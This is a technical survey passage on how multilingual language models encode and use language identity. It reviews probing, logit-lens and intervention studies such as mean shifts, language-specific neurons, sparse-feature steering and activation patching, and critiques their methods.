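Libovický and colleagues describe the hidden states as only moderately language-neutral. They also tried to find each sentence's translation among 3,000 candidates by choosing the one with the nearest hidden state. This succeeded 77.6% of the time for mBERT and 88.3% for XLM-R, averaged over 30 combinations of six languages. A linear map fitted on other translations raised the scores to 98.3% and 99.6%. The hidden states therefore encode meaning very similarly in all six languages, with differences between languages that a simple map can remove.

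They also tried to remove language identity from mBERT's hidden states by continuing its training with a penalty whenever a classifier could identify the language. Probe accuracy fell from 93.5% to 79.6% on the special token at the start of each sentence, but only from 96.0% to 95.1% on averaged hidden states. They take this as support for the idea that the language shows in function words and sentence structure, which are present throughout a sentence.

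Another test subtracted each language's average hidden state from the hidden states of its sentences. This operation, called centring, is also used in later work to improve transfer. Probe accuracy for mBERT fell from 96.0% to 85.3%. The remaining accuracy is hard to explain, although it seems to show that much of the language signal isn't a constant displacement. Once every language has an average of exactly zero, a linear probe trained in the usual way should do no better than chance. Its loss is convex, and the gradient is zero when the probe gives the hidden state zero weight, so zero weight is already optimal. In a parallel test on static word vectors for 44 languages, centring did reduce accuracy to chance, from 99.5% to 2.3%. The 85.3% therefore suggests that the subtracted averages didn't quite match the probe's data, or that the probe wasn't strictly linear.

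When Libovický and colleagues grouped languages by the similarity of their average mBERT representations, the groups largely matched language families, scoring 82 out of 100 compared with 62 for random grouping. The groups from XLM-R matched families less closely, scoring 69, even though languages can be identified almost as well from its hidden states.

### From 20% to over 90% in one layer

Six newer models gave a very different result at layer 0. In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee (2025) trained probes on these models' layers, 268 by their count, using XNLI sentences in English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese. The table gives the accuracy of their linear probes, averaged over the five languages. Guessing would score 20%.

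| Model | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Last layer | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 96.2 |
| OpenMath2-8B | 20.0 | 99.7 | 97.8 | 95.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.9 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 95.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17.8 | 95.0 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| OpenR1-7B | 18.5 | 92.8 | 97.2 | 94.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.9 | 93.4 | 88.4 | 85.5 |

Kim and Lee write that accuracy exceeds 90% in all layers after layer 0. This holds for most of these models but not for GPT-OSS-20B, where accuracy on Chinese sentences was only 59.2% at the last layer. Still, the jump in accuracy from layer 0 to layer 1 is large in every model. Kim and Lee interpret this jump as an "early structural reorganization stage" in which the first layer rapidly separates the languages.

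Wu and Dredze got 96% at layer 0 with 99 languages, so the new models' token vectors can hardly be uninformative about five. The likely explanation is where Kim and Lee placed the probe. They used only the hidden state of the final token. If all sentences end in the same token $c$, the probe receives the same vector $e_c$ every time at layer 0 and can only guess. In the first layer, attention adds information from the other tokens. Leaving out normalisation and treating the attention heads as one, the new hidden state is

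$$h^{(1)}_T = e_c + \sum_{t \le T} \alpha_t\, V e_{x_t} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

where $e_{x_t}$ is the vector of the token at position $t$, $\alpha_t$ is its attention weight and $V$ is a learned matrix. The sum is a weighted average of the sentence's token vectors, passed through a matrix. It resembles the plain average from which Wu and Dredze could already read the language at layer 0. On this account, the first layer copies information about the language to the final position but doesn't create it.

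Kim and Lee don't say whether they added an end marker, padding or a prompt template, but their scores for individual languages fit this explanation. A probe that always receives the same vector must give the same answer every time, so each training run scores 100% on one language and 0% on the other four. Their total of 2,680 experiments implies five runs for each layer and type of probe, so scores averaged over the runs should be multiples of 20%. At layer 0, Llama-3.1-8B scored 20% on every language, and OpenMath2-8B scored 20% on English, 40% each on French and German, and 0% on Spanish and Chinese.

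The other four models' scores are less regular, so their final tokens probably varied a little. But the final token can't usually have been the sentence's own punctuation, because Chinese has its own full stop. The probe would have used it to recognise most Chinese sentences at layer 0, where no model scored above 26.2% on Chinese.

A constant final token is a good control because the token itself can't reveal the language. The experiment therefore shows that one layer is enough to spread information about the language to a position that had none. It doesn't show how much of this the model has learned, since even an untrained attention layer mixes tokens. A comparison with random weights would help.

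### Whether the models ignore surface features

Kim and Lee also conclude that these models don't rely on surface features such as script to tell languages apart, but on deeper structure in their hidden states, which depends on what they were trained on. They base this argument on a comparison between the probe and the output vocabulary, in which they assigned each token to the language whose probe vector $w_\ell$ was most similar to the token's output vector. For Spanish, French and German, at most 2% of the tokens assigned to each language actually belonged to it, measured in the layer where that language was assigned the most tokens.

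The low scores may come from the rule used to assign tokens to languages. For these three languages, the rule relies on accented characters, so "niño" can count as Spanish but "casa" can't, although both are ordinary Spanish words. Most words in these languages have no accents, so the scores would be low even if the probe vectors matched each language's vocabulary perfectly.

The score for Chinese was 16.4% in models trained on a lot of Chinese and 3.9% in models trained mostly on English. Kim and Lee attribute the difference to how the training data affects the model's geometry. But if tokens were assigned to languages at random, the expected score would equal the share of Chinese tokens in the vocabulary. A tokenizer with more Chinese tokens would therefore raise the score without any change in the hidden states, and the paper reports no baseline for this.

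So the conclusion about surface features doesn't follow. Common words such as "the", "que" and "der" are surface features too, and they can separate English, Spanish, French and German even though script alone can't. The paper's introduction lists script and word frequency among what the language directions capture. A later version, *Language Directions in Multilingual LLMs* (Kim and Lee, 2026), still reports the jump but leaves the claim about surface features out of its abstract.

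### Two probes over 204 languages

In *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025) extended probing to 204 languages. They used FLORES-200, which contains the same sentences in every language, so a probe can't identify a language by its typical topics. They compared Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small general language model, with LaBSE, an encoder trained to give translations similar vectors.

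They averaged the hidden states of each sentence, then identified its language separately with a linear probe and with a vote among the 256 nearest sentences in a reference set of 200 sentences per language. The last two columns give F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 100. The similarity column gives the average cosine similarity between translations over seven datasets.

| Model | Layer | Similarity of translations | Linear probe | Nearest neighbours |
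|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | first | 0.59 | 94.2 | 83.7 |
| | middle | 0.92 | 91.8 | 55.3 |
| | last | 0.37 | 92.5 | 71.7 |
| LaBSE | first | 0.63 | 95.1 | 88.4 |
| | middle | 0.76 | 94.2 | 78.9 |
| | last | 0.75 | 70.9 | 3.9 |

A linear probe can identify the language from Qwen's middle layer almost as well as from its first layer, but judging by nearest neighbours, much of the language information seems to be lost by the middle layer. The two methods measure different properties of the same hidden states. Suppose two languages differ by 1 along a single direction, while differences in meaning scatter sentences by 10 or more along hundreds of others. A linear probe can separate the languages perfectly using that one direction, but a sentence's nearest neighbours will be sentences with similar meanings in either language.

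The gap was even wider on a test set of mostly local languages from Indonesia, where the linear probe scored 87.1 and the nearest neighbours 25.1 in Qwen's middle layer. Lopo and colleagues warn that linear probes can hide changes between layers because the probes learn to pick out whatever signal remains.

A similarity of 0.92 between translations also needs to be compared with the similarity between unrelated sentences, because hidden states often point in much the same direction regardless of content. This property is called anisotropy, and *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) attributes failures of multilingual interpretability methods to it.

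Neither probe measures how a change of language affects the task classifier's output, which matters most for zero-shot transfer. Suppose the classifier scores a hidden state $h$ by $w_{\text{task}} \cdot h$, and switching from English to Swahili adds a vector $v$ to $h$. The score changes by $w_{\text{task}} \cdot v$, which is zero whenever $v$ is at right angles to $w_{\text{task}}$, however large $v$ is. Languages can therefore be very easy to tell apart in the hidden states without any effect on the task. A shift too small to change a state's nearest neighbours could still do harm if it moved the score in the wrong direction. Lopo and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the similarity of two languages' hidden states and transfer between them, averaging 0.16 for Qwen and 0.12 for LaBSE over four tasks.

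### Decoding English from Llama 2

All the probes so far test which language the input is in. Other studies examine which language a model uses internally, often described as whether a chatbot "thinks in English". *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) studies this in Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English.

Their tool was the logit lens, which needs no training. A language model normally turns only its last hidden state into a prediction, by taking the inner product with an output vector $u_x$ for each token $x$. Hidden states have the same size at every layer, so a researcher can apply the same step early:

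$$p_j(x) = \frac{e^{\,u_x \cdot h^{(j)}}}{\sum_{y} e^{\,u_y \cdot h^{(j)}}}$$

The result is the prediction the model would make if it stopped after layer $j$.

In one test, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower). Wendler and colleagues chose words for which both the Chinese translation and its English equivalent were single tokens, so they could read both probabilities directly. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, they found three phases:

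- In layers 1 to 40, the lens gave a nearly uniform distribution over the vocabulary, and neither "flower" nor the Chinese word stood out.
- In layers 41 to 70, the distribution was sharp and English words dominated.
- In layers 71 to 80, the correct Chinese words took over.

The pattern was similar when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence, and in tests with German, French and Russian. It was weaker when the model only had to repeat a word. In the Chinese version of that task, the Chinese word rose alongside the English one.

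Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama 2's middle layers work with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They don't conclude that the model translates into English and then into Chinese, because the hidden states in the middle phase pointed mostly in directions that hardly affect the next-token scores. On a scale where a typical output vector scores 100%, the hidden states scored about 20% in this phase, rising to 30% in the last.

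The formula shows how this could happen. Suppose the middle layers contain a vector $c$ for the concept of a flower and nothing yet that selects an output language. The lens will rank "flower" above its Chinese equivalent if $c$ has a larger dot product with $u_{\text{flower}}$ than with the Chinese word's vector, which is plausible in a model that learned the concept mainly from English text. This ranking would not require the model to have translated anything into English.

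### How far the English pattern extends

Some later studies support a central role for English. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applied the logit lens to mathematics problems in several languages and found that the correct answer emerged through a similar progression of layers in each. Hidden states for languages with a lot of training text were more like those for English, which the paper interprets as convergence on an English-centred pathway. But similarity between two languages is symmetric, so the measure alone can't identify English as the centre.

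*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tests this more directly with a GPT-2 model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, and no English. The paper measures how evenly the model's internal features respond to the four languages. This evenness rose to a peak in layers 5 and 6 and then fell, as it did in a model trained mostly on English, so the middle layers can become multilingual without English. *LinguaMap* describes a similar pattern, with shared meaning in the early and middle layers and language-specific output in the late ones.

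The training mix affects which words the lens decodes. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) compared three models, Qwen-3, Swallow and CAT-Thinking, at the point where they begin to reason about a problem. Qwen-3 moved towards English tokens in earlier layers than the other two. In the last few layers, Swallow moved towards English tokens and CAT-Thinking towards non-English ones. The researchers could only classify tokens as English or non-English, because Japanese and Chinese share too many characters to separate token by token.

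Latin letters can also be misleading. *RomanLens* (2025) found that when a model was about to write in a non-Latin script, romanized pieces of the target word often appeared in the last six or seven layers before the native script did. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) reports the same sequence in the middle-to-upper layers. Counting every token in Latin letters as English would make these romanized pieces look like an English stage. Wendler and colleagues avoided this by tracking particular English words.

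### Three probes on the same hidden states

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested whether different probes for a model's internal language agree. They compared three methods on up to 12 models and 27 languages:

- The raw logit lens works as described above.
- The tuned lens first applies a correction to the hidden state, trained separately for each layer to predict the final hidden state.
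- The geometric probe, a Gaussian mixture, fits a bell-shaped cloud to the hidden states of each language and measures which cloud a new hidden state fits best.

With equal prior weight on each language, the geometric probe gives language $\ell$ the probability

$$q(\ell) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_m \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_m, \Sigma_m)}$$

where $\mu_\ell$ and $\Sigma_\ell$ describe the centre and spread of the cloud. This is Bayes' rule, with the hidden state as the evidence in place of the text.

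No list of correct next words exists for ordinary exam questions in ten languages other than English. Bayazit and colleagues therefore used the two lenses to generate short continuations from the middle of each question and identified their language with a separate program. They applied the geometric probe to the hidden states at the same positions.

The raw logit lens gave English much more probability than the geometric probe did, while the probe favoured the question's language. The gap was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. In Apertus, the most multilingual model tested, both methods gave English little weight, but the geometric probe sometimes favoured a language that was neither English nor the question's. The tuned lens also favoured the question's language.

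Each of the three methods can skew the results. The tuned lens is trained towards the final output, so it could convert an English intermediate stage into the language the model eventually writes, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The geometric probe learns from hidden states labelled by input language, which biases it towards that language. Bayazit and colleagues' version lets each dimension vary independently within a cloud, whereas *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* also models the correlations between dimensions, and needs a small added constant to keep the calculation stable. The raw logit lens relies on the output step being meaningful at layers it wasn't trained for, and for some models its continuations were hard to interpret.

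Bayazit and colleagues also compared the geometric probe and the logit lens during training, following OLMo-2 and Apertus from about 210 billion to 4 trillion tokens. The two methods seldom chose the same language at any stage. The exam subject and later training to follow instructions had little effect.

The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the geometric probe identifies which language's text usually produces such a hidden state, while the lens identifies which language's words the model would produce if it stopped there. A hidden state in the middle of a French question could clearly come from French text and still give English words the highest scores. Bayazit and colleagues stress that there is no ground truth for deciding which method better reflects the computation.

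The question "do models work in English?" is therefore too vague to have one answer. In models trained mostly on English, English words are often the easiest to decode from the middle layers. This is good evidence of an English bias, but it does not show that such models first translate their input into English.

### Script, vocabulary and topic

A probe trained to recognise Hindi can succeed by recognising anything that usually accompanies Hindi, most obviously its script. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) tested the role of script by converting text from non-Latin scripts into Latin letters, which keeps the words and their order. The researchers looked for units in Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B that responded mainly to one language. The units they found with romanised text overlapped little with those for the same language in its own script, and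 hardly at all with those for English.

Many apparent language units therefore depend on how the text is written. But some of the difference may come from the unfamiliar spellings and different tokens that automatic romanization produces. Script also can't be the whole explanation, since probes separate languages that share the Latin alphabet.

Topic is easier to control for. Wikipedia articles in different languages cover different places and people, so the probes of Wu and Dredze and of Libovický and colleagues could have identified languages partly by topic. Lopo and colleagues used translations of the same sentences, and their linear probes still scored above 90 in Qwen, so probes can identify a language without topic differences.

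Vocabulary is the hardest factor to separate, because words are a large part of what distinguishes languages. A useful test would probe the hidden state of a token that two languages share, such as "Gift" in English and German, at the same position in sentences from each language. Only the context could then reveal the language. Kim and Lee's constant final token comes close to this test, but the surrounding sentences still contain words that reveal the language.

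Even then, a successful probe would show only that the hidden states encode the language, not that the model uses this information. The same caution applies to the lens, which *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* calls "suggestive rather than causal evidence".

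## Intervention studies: changing the language signal inside a model

Intervention studies test whether later layers use the language information that probes detect. Researchers change the hidden state partway through a run and compare the output with that of an ordinary run.

Intervention studies can either remove the language signal or replace it. If the model's answers are just as good without the signal, the task didn't depend on it. If replacing an English signal with a French one makes the model write French, later layers respond to the signal. Both tests need a control, such as an equally large change in a random direction, because almost any big change to a hidden state makes the output worse.

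### Shifting a language's mean

In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) studied the smaller version of XLM-R, which has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. For each of 88 languages, they collected the hidden states of about 262,000 tokens of web text and computed their mean, $\mu_A$. They then found the directions in which that language's hidden states varied most around the mean. For the median language, 335 directions covered most of the variation.

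To test whether XLM-R relied on these directions, they discarded everything else in the hidden states at one layer:

$$\mathrm{Proj}_A(h) = V_A V_A^{\top}(h - \mu_A) + \mu_A$$

where the columns of $V_A$ are the directions for language $A$. XLM-R's predictions became only slightly worse. They became much worse when the researchers used the directions and mean of a different language. But when they used the other language's directions and kept the original mean, the middle layers lost only a little more than with the language's own directions. The languages therefore form clouds of similar shape around different centres. Measured directly and ignoring the means, the average difference between two languages' clouds in layers 6 to 11 was equivalent to a rotation of less than five degrees.

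A sentence and its translation can be in different places within their languages' clouds even when the clouds have similar shapes. For example, the networks described earlier that learned only addition used the same directions for both languages but assigned them to different numbers.

If the languages differ mainly in their centres, it should be possible to move a hidden state from language $A$ to language $B$ by adding the difference:

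$$h' = h + (\mu_B - \mu_A)$$

This shift made XLM-R predict many more tokens from language $B$. Combining it with a projection onto $B$'s directions had the largest effect, raising the share of predicted tokens in $B$'s vocabulary from 10% to 47% and lowering the share in $A$'s from 75% to 21%. The 10% reflects tokens that both languages use. These figures are averages over many language pairs and over interventions at single layers, and results varied widely between pairs.

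XLM-R has no language tag, so it must have computed the displacement from the tokens. When it predicts tokens, then, the text reveals the language, the hidden states encode it, and the later layers use it.

*Looking for Clues of Language in Multilingual BERT to Improve Cross-lingual Generalization* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) examines whether the new tokens have the right meaning, which counting tokens by language doesn't show. The researchers applied the same shift in mBERT's tenth layer, multiplied by a strength α. Many of the new tokens were translations of the input tokens, even in Swahili and Urdu, but the words were exchanged one by one and the output fell far short of a translation. A small shift towards French turned one English sentence into "girl qui can help me est all la way across town". Larger values of α converted more tokens, but the largest produced mostly commas and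 function words. Negative values left the output in the original language.

### When an offset breaks a classifier

Transfer depends on whether the displacement between languages affects the classifier's predictions. In a simplified example, each hidden state has only two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and a classifier is trained on English. Negative examples lie at $x = -1$ and positive ones at $x = 1$, both with $y = 0$, so the classifier learns to predict "positive" whenever $x$ is above zero.

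| Test data | Negative example | Positive example | Classifier's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | both correct |
| Target language, offset of 1.5 along y | (−1, 1.5) | (1, 1.5) | both correct |
| Target language, offset of 1.5 along x | (0.5, 0) | (2.5, 0) | "positive" for both |
| The same after centring | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | both correct |

The offset along $y$ is harmless because the classifier ignores $y$. The same offset along $x$ pushes the negative example across the boundary. Centring subtracts the target language's mean, here (1.5, 0), and corrects the error without any labelled examples in the target language.

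Even an offset along $x$ does harm only if it is large enough to move examples across the boundary. An offset of 0.9 would not have changed any answers.

A linear language probe would be misleading in these two cases, because the harmful offset is harder to detect than the harmless one. The probe could separate the languages perfectly when the offset is along $y$, where the offset does no harm. With the offset along $x$, the four points alternate between English and the target language, so no single cut can classify more than three of them correctly.

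Centring also has limits, even in this small example. If 90% of the text used to compute the target mean were positive, the mean would be 2.3, and subtracting it would move the two points to −1.8 and 0.2. The classifier would still label both correctly, but the positive one only narrowly. Centring can't help if the target language has its positive examples at $x = -1$ and its negative ones at $x = 1$, because its mean is already zero.

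### Centring and removal in practice

Liu and colleagues tested whether adjusting for language means helps real classifiers. They fine-tuned mBERT on English for two tasks, labelling parts of speech and finding the grammatical links between words (dependency parsing), and tested it on 13 other languages. They estimated each language's mean from about 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. In one version, they subtracted each language's mean from its hidden states during both fine-tuning and testing. In the other, they fine-tuned as usual, then shifted the target language's hidden states at test time so that their mean matched the English mean.

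Both versions improved part-of-speech tagging in most languages, but neither helped Vietnamese, and the shift didn't help Thai. Only centring helped parsing. The researchers suspect that parsing depends more on differences in grammar, such as whether the main word of a phrase comes first or last, which moving the mean can't remove.

The two operations also had different effects when the researchers used mBERT to find translations of sentences. On one test set, shifting German to the English mean raised the score from 63.2 to 65.8, while centring both languages lowered it to 59.6. The search used cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between vectors, measured from the origin. Centring makes the vectors shorter, so the same small error in an estimated mean changes their angles more.

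Centring or shifting the hidden states also requires knowing which language's mean to subtract. The method therefore reintroduces a language tag, although a separate program could infer it from the text.

A recent study removed more than the mean. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, computed the average hidden state for each of several languages in current language models and found the main directions along which these averages differ. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $M$, they removed the language signal by

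$$\hat{h} = h - \lambda\, M M^{\top} h$$

where λ sets how much of it to take out. They tested ten models on school mathematics problems in 11 languages. The average score rose in every model, by between 0.5 and 3.5 points.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that reasoning and language are separable, and that language-specific signals can get in the way of reasoning. The evidence for separation is stronger than the evidence for interference. If the models needed the signal to solve the problems, scores should have fallen, but they rose slightly. These gains may not all come from treating languages more alike. In the model with the largest average gain, a version of Llama, the English score rose by 5.6 points, more than the model's average gain.

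The same intervention had a much larger effect on the language of the answers. As the researchers removed more of the signal, the models increasingly answered in English, whatever the language of the question. Removing it from the upper layers had the largest effect. The researchers therefore removed the signal from the middle layers and restored it in the upper layers, and the models answered in the right language about as often as before. So these models could solve a problem without the language signal in their middle layers, but needed it in their upper layers to answer in the right language.

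### Language-specific neurons

A mean is spread over all the numbers in a hidden state, but other researchers have looked for individual parts of the network that control a language. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) searched the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes every position separately. A neuron there produces one number per token and counts as active when that number is above zero.

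They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of several languages through Llama 2 and recorded how often each neuron was active. After scaling a neuron's rates to add up to one, $p'_1, \ldots, p'_L$, they computed the entropy:

$$\mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_{k=1}^{L} p'_k \log p'_k$$

A neuron active only in French scores 0, while one equally active in seven languages scores log 7, about 1.95. Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, leaving out those rarely active in any language. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, this gave about 23,000 neurons, with about 7,000 in the second layer and only about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47. The number rose again towards the top layers.

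They then set the activations of one language's neurons to zero and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers to open questions on a scale of 1 to 10. In a separate test, they raised the neurons to their average activation for that language and counted how often the model answered in the language of the question.

| Language | Rating, normal | Rating, its neurons off | Right language, normal | Right language, its neurons raised |
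|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 2.46 | 87% | 99% |
| French | 4.19 | 2.50 | 73% | 90% |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.01 | 81% | 93% |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 2.74 | 60% | 97% |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 2.84 | 40% | 99% |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 1.84 | 79% | 100% |

Switching off random neurons changed the ratings by at most 0.26, so losing neurons doesn't by itself explain the damage. Increasing the activation of the right neurons made wrong-language answers much rarer. Content ratings fell slightly, and only for the Vietnamese answers.

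Neurons selected for one language can also affect others. Switching off the Spanish neurons lowered the French rating to 2.57, almost as far as switching off the French ones did. Switching off the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Spanish rating from 3.51 to 2.49, although the two languages are unrelated. Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons, probably because the languages share characters. The entropy score selects neurons that respond to text in one language, but many of them may be responding to its script, as *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* found for many of the units it selected with the same score.

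English had only 836 such neurons, compared with 5,000 to 6,200 for each of the other languages. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) also found the fewest for English in every model it tested. Both papers suggest that English dominates the training text so much that models process it with neurons they use for everything.

These neurons affect which language a model writes, but changing them does little to improve zero-shot transfer. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) changed such neurons in models tested on XNLI and question answering, which raised scores by less than one point for languages with little training text. As with the mathematics problems, the language signal seems to matter mainly for the language of the output.

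Selecting only neurons specific to one language may also miss part of the mechanism. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) looked for neurons that move hidden states between language-specific regions and a shared one. Most neurons that move hidden states into the shared region were not specific to any language, while most that move them back out were.

### Sparse features

One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which may explain some of the side effects. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to break a hidden state into cleaner parts. It approximates the hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

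$$h \approx b + \sum_f a_f\, d_f$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and most of the strengths $a_f$ are zero. Researchers call each direction $d_f$ a feature, and they can steer a model by adding or subtracting a feature.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAE-LAPE, which applies the entropy score to features instead of neurons. The method selects a feature only if it is active in at least 98% of the texts in one language and less than half as often in any other. Of two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, 540 met this requirement for one of 15 languages. Suppressing one language's features worsened predictions mainly in that language, and harmed other languages less than suppressing neurons did.

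Adding the features could switch the language of the output. Andrylie and colleagues had the model generate text without a prompt, 100 times for each language and steering strength. Stronger steering produced more text in the intended language but also more incoherent text. When the steered model wrote code, it sometimes kept the programming keywords in English and switched only the comments and quoted text, so steering didn't simply block English tokens.

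Changing a single feature can be enough to switch a model's output language. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the features of Gemma 2 9B on 1,000 English sentences and their translations, and picked those whose average strength differed most. They then added that difference to one feature, in one layer, while the model continued 500 English prompts. For comparison, they gave an instruction-tuned version of the model the same prompts, preceded by "Please generate in Chinese" or the equivalent for another language. They also scored how similar in meaning each output was to its prompt, with a maximum of 1, and gave outputs in the wrong language a 0.

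| | Chinese | Japanese | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right language, one feature steered | 97.8% | 93.8% | 88.8% | 85.2% |
| Right language, instruction | 35.6% | 59.8% | 78.6% | 62.6% |
| Similarity to prompt, one feature steered | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Similarity to prompt, instruction | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

Steering produced the right language far more often. The similarity scores are harder to compare because they include wrong-language outputs. Dividing each score by the success rate gives the average for outputs in the right language, which is about 0.46 to 0.52 with steering and 0.74 to 0.78 with an instruction. Outputs in the right language therefore stayed closer to the prompt with an instruction than with steering. Some of this difference may come from the models, since a model trained to follow instructions may restate the question. Chou and colleagues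 reported the best of three candidate features, which favours steering. Steering worked best for Spanish and French at layers 29 to 36 of 42.

*LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) reduced the data needed to find such features to about 100 sentences in the target language. The method keeps features that are active in every sentence, then discards those that are also always active in random strings of tokens, since these respond to something other than language. This left fewer than five features per language in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the two strongest features in a layer raised the model's loss substantially for that language and hardly at all for others. The effect was generally largest in the later layers. English was again the exception, as removing its features changed almost nothing.

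In the steering test, three models had to translate an English sentence "into a target language" that the prompt didn't name. The score was the share of outputs in the right language times the BLEU score. LangFIR averaged 21.8 over 12 languages. Shifting by the difference between average hidden states (the mean shift), much as Chang and colleagues did in XLM-R, scored 20.5. The prompt without steering scored 1.6, and naming the language in the prompt scored 30.8. When the models had to answer questions about a long English passage in another language, naming the language scored only 10.8 because they almost always answered in English. LangFIR scored 19.4 on this task and the mean shift 18.9.

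Sparse features are easier to interpret than a mean, but they control the output language only slightly better. Wong and colleagues also tested mostly languages with plenty of training text, so their results may not apply to less common ones.

### Changing the concept and the language separately

Steering shows that a language signal can change the output language, but not whether the model keeps this signal separate from the content of the output. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *Separating Tongue from Thought* using activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another.

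They gave Llama 2 7B five examples of word translation and then a new word to translate. One run translated the German word for "book" into Italian. The other translated the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. The researchers copied the hidden state at the last position of the first prompt into the second run, at one layer at a time, for 200 such pairs. The most likely answer depended on the layer:

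- When they copied a hidden state from layers 0 to 11, the model still gave the Chinese word for "lemon".
- From about layer 12 to layer 16, it gave "limone", the Italian word for "lemon".
- From about layer 16 on, it gave "libro", the Italian word for "book".

In the middle range, the copied hidden state already encoded the output language but not the word to translate. The model therefore determines the output language before the concept, at least at the position where it generates the answer.

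Dumas and colleagues saw two possible explanations. The model might represent the concept independently of language and then express it in the output language. Or it might hold a German version of "book" and translate from German to Italian. To decide between them, they averaged the hidden states for the same concept over prompts in several languages. If each hidden state is a concept vector plus a language vector, the average of $k$ of them is

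$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (z_C + z_{\ell_i}) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

Researchers averaged the hidden states for "book" over five input languages and put the average in place of the word "lemon" in a French-to-Chinese prompt. The model then gave the Chinese word for "book", with a higher probability than when they copied a hidden state from a single language. If concept and language were entangled, the model should have had difficulty using the average. Instead, averaging preserved the concept and mixed only the language. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not bring the same improvement, so the benefit came from mixing languages. The result also held in several other models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Aya 23, a model built to be multilingual.

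This is good evidence for shared concepts, but the ones tested were simple. The researchers note that they didn't test words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, which have no direct equivalent in other languages. They also note that parallel work on recalling facts found the opposite order, with the concept settled before the language, so the order may depend on the task.

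*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) found sparse features in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B that respond to number, gender or tense in many languages. Removing only these shared features reduced the accuracy of classifiers for the same grammatical properties to near chance in all the languages, so the classifiers had relied on the shared features rather than on language-specific ones.

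### A layer map of Gemma 3

*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) extended patching from single words to whole sentences, with stricter controls. Its main model was the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 without instruction training, which has 34 layers.

They looked for sentences that the model translated well in one direction and badly in another, such as well from Hindi to English but badly from Kashmiri to English. They then copied the hidden state at the last position of the prompt that gave the good translation into the run that gave the bad one, one layer at a time, and let the model write its translation. They did this for 22 pairs of translation directions.

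A better translation after patching could have two causes. The copied hidden state might carry the content of the sentence, or only a general signal such as "write English". Qian and Scherrer separated these by comparing four kinds of patch:

- the hidden state from the good run on the same sentence;
- the hidden state from a good run on a different sentence;
- the average hidden state over all the good runs;
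- the original hidden state plus the difference between the good and bad averages, which is a mean shift.

Only the patch from the same sentence contains that sentence's content, so if all four patches work equally well, they can't be transferring content.

In six of the pairs, the good run translated into English and the bad run into another language. Patching did almost nothing before layer 15. Between layers 15 and 16, all four patches began to switch the output to English. The researchers scored outputs from 0 to 100 by their overlap with a human English translation. Between those two layers, the gain over the unpatched run rose from 8.0 to 28.5 points with the patch from the same sentence, and from 7.8 to 28.5 with a patch from a different sentence. The signal at layer 16 therefore does not depend on the sentence's content, and adding a single vector is enough to reproduce it.

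Content began to matter at layer 17, where the gain was 36.1 points when the patch came from the same sentence and 31.8 when it came from a different one. The clearest test used pairs of runs that translated into the same language, so the patch couldn't change the language. In these pairs, a layer 17 patch from the same sentence improved the translation by 1.8 points, while one from a different sentence made it 2.4 points worse. At layer 16, the two patches differed by only 0.4 points.

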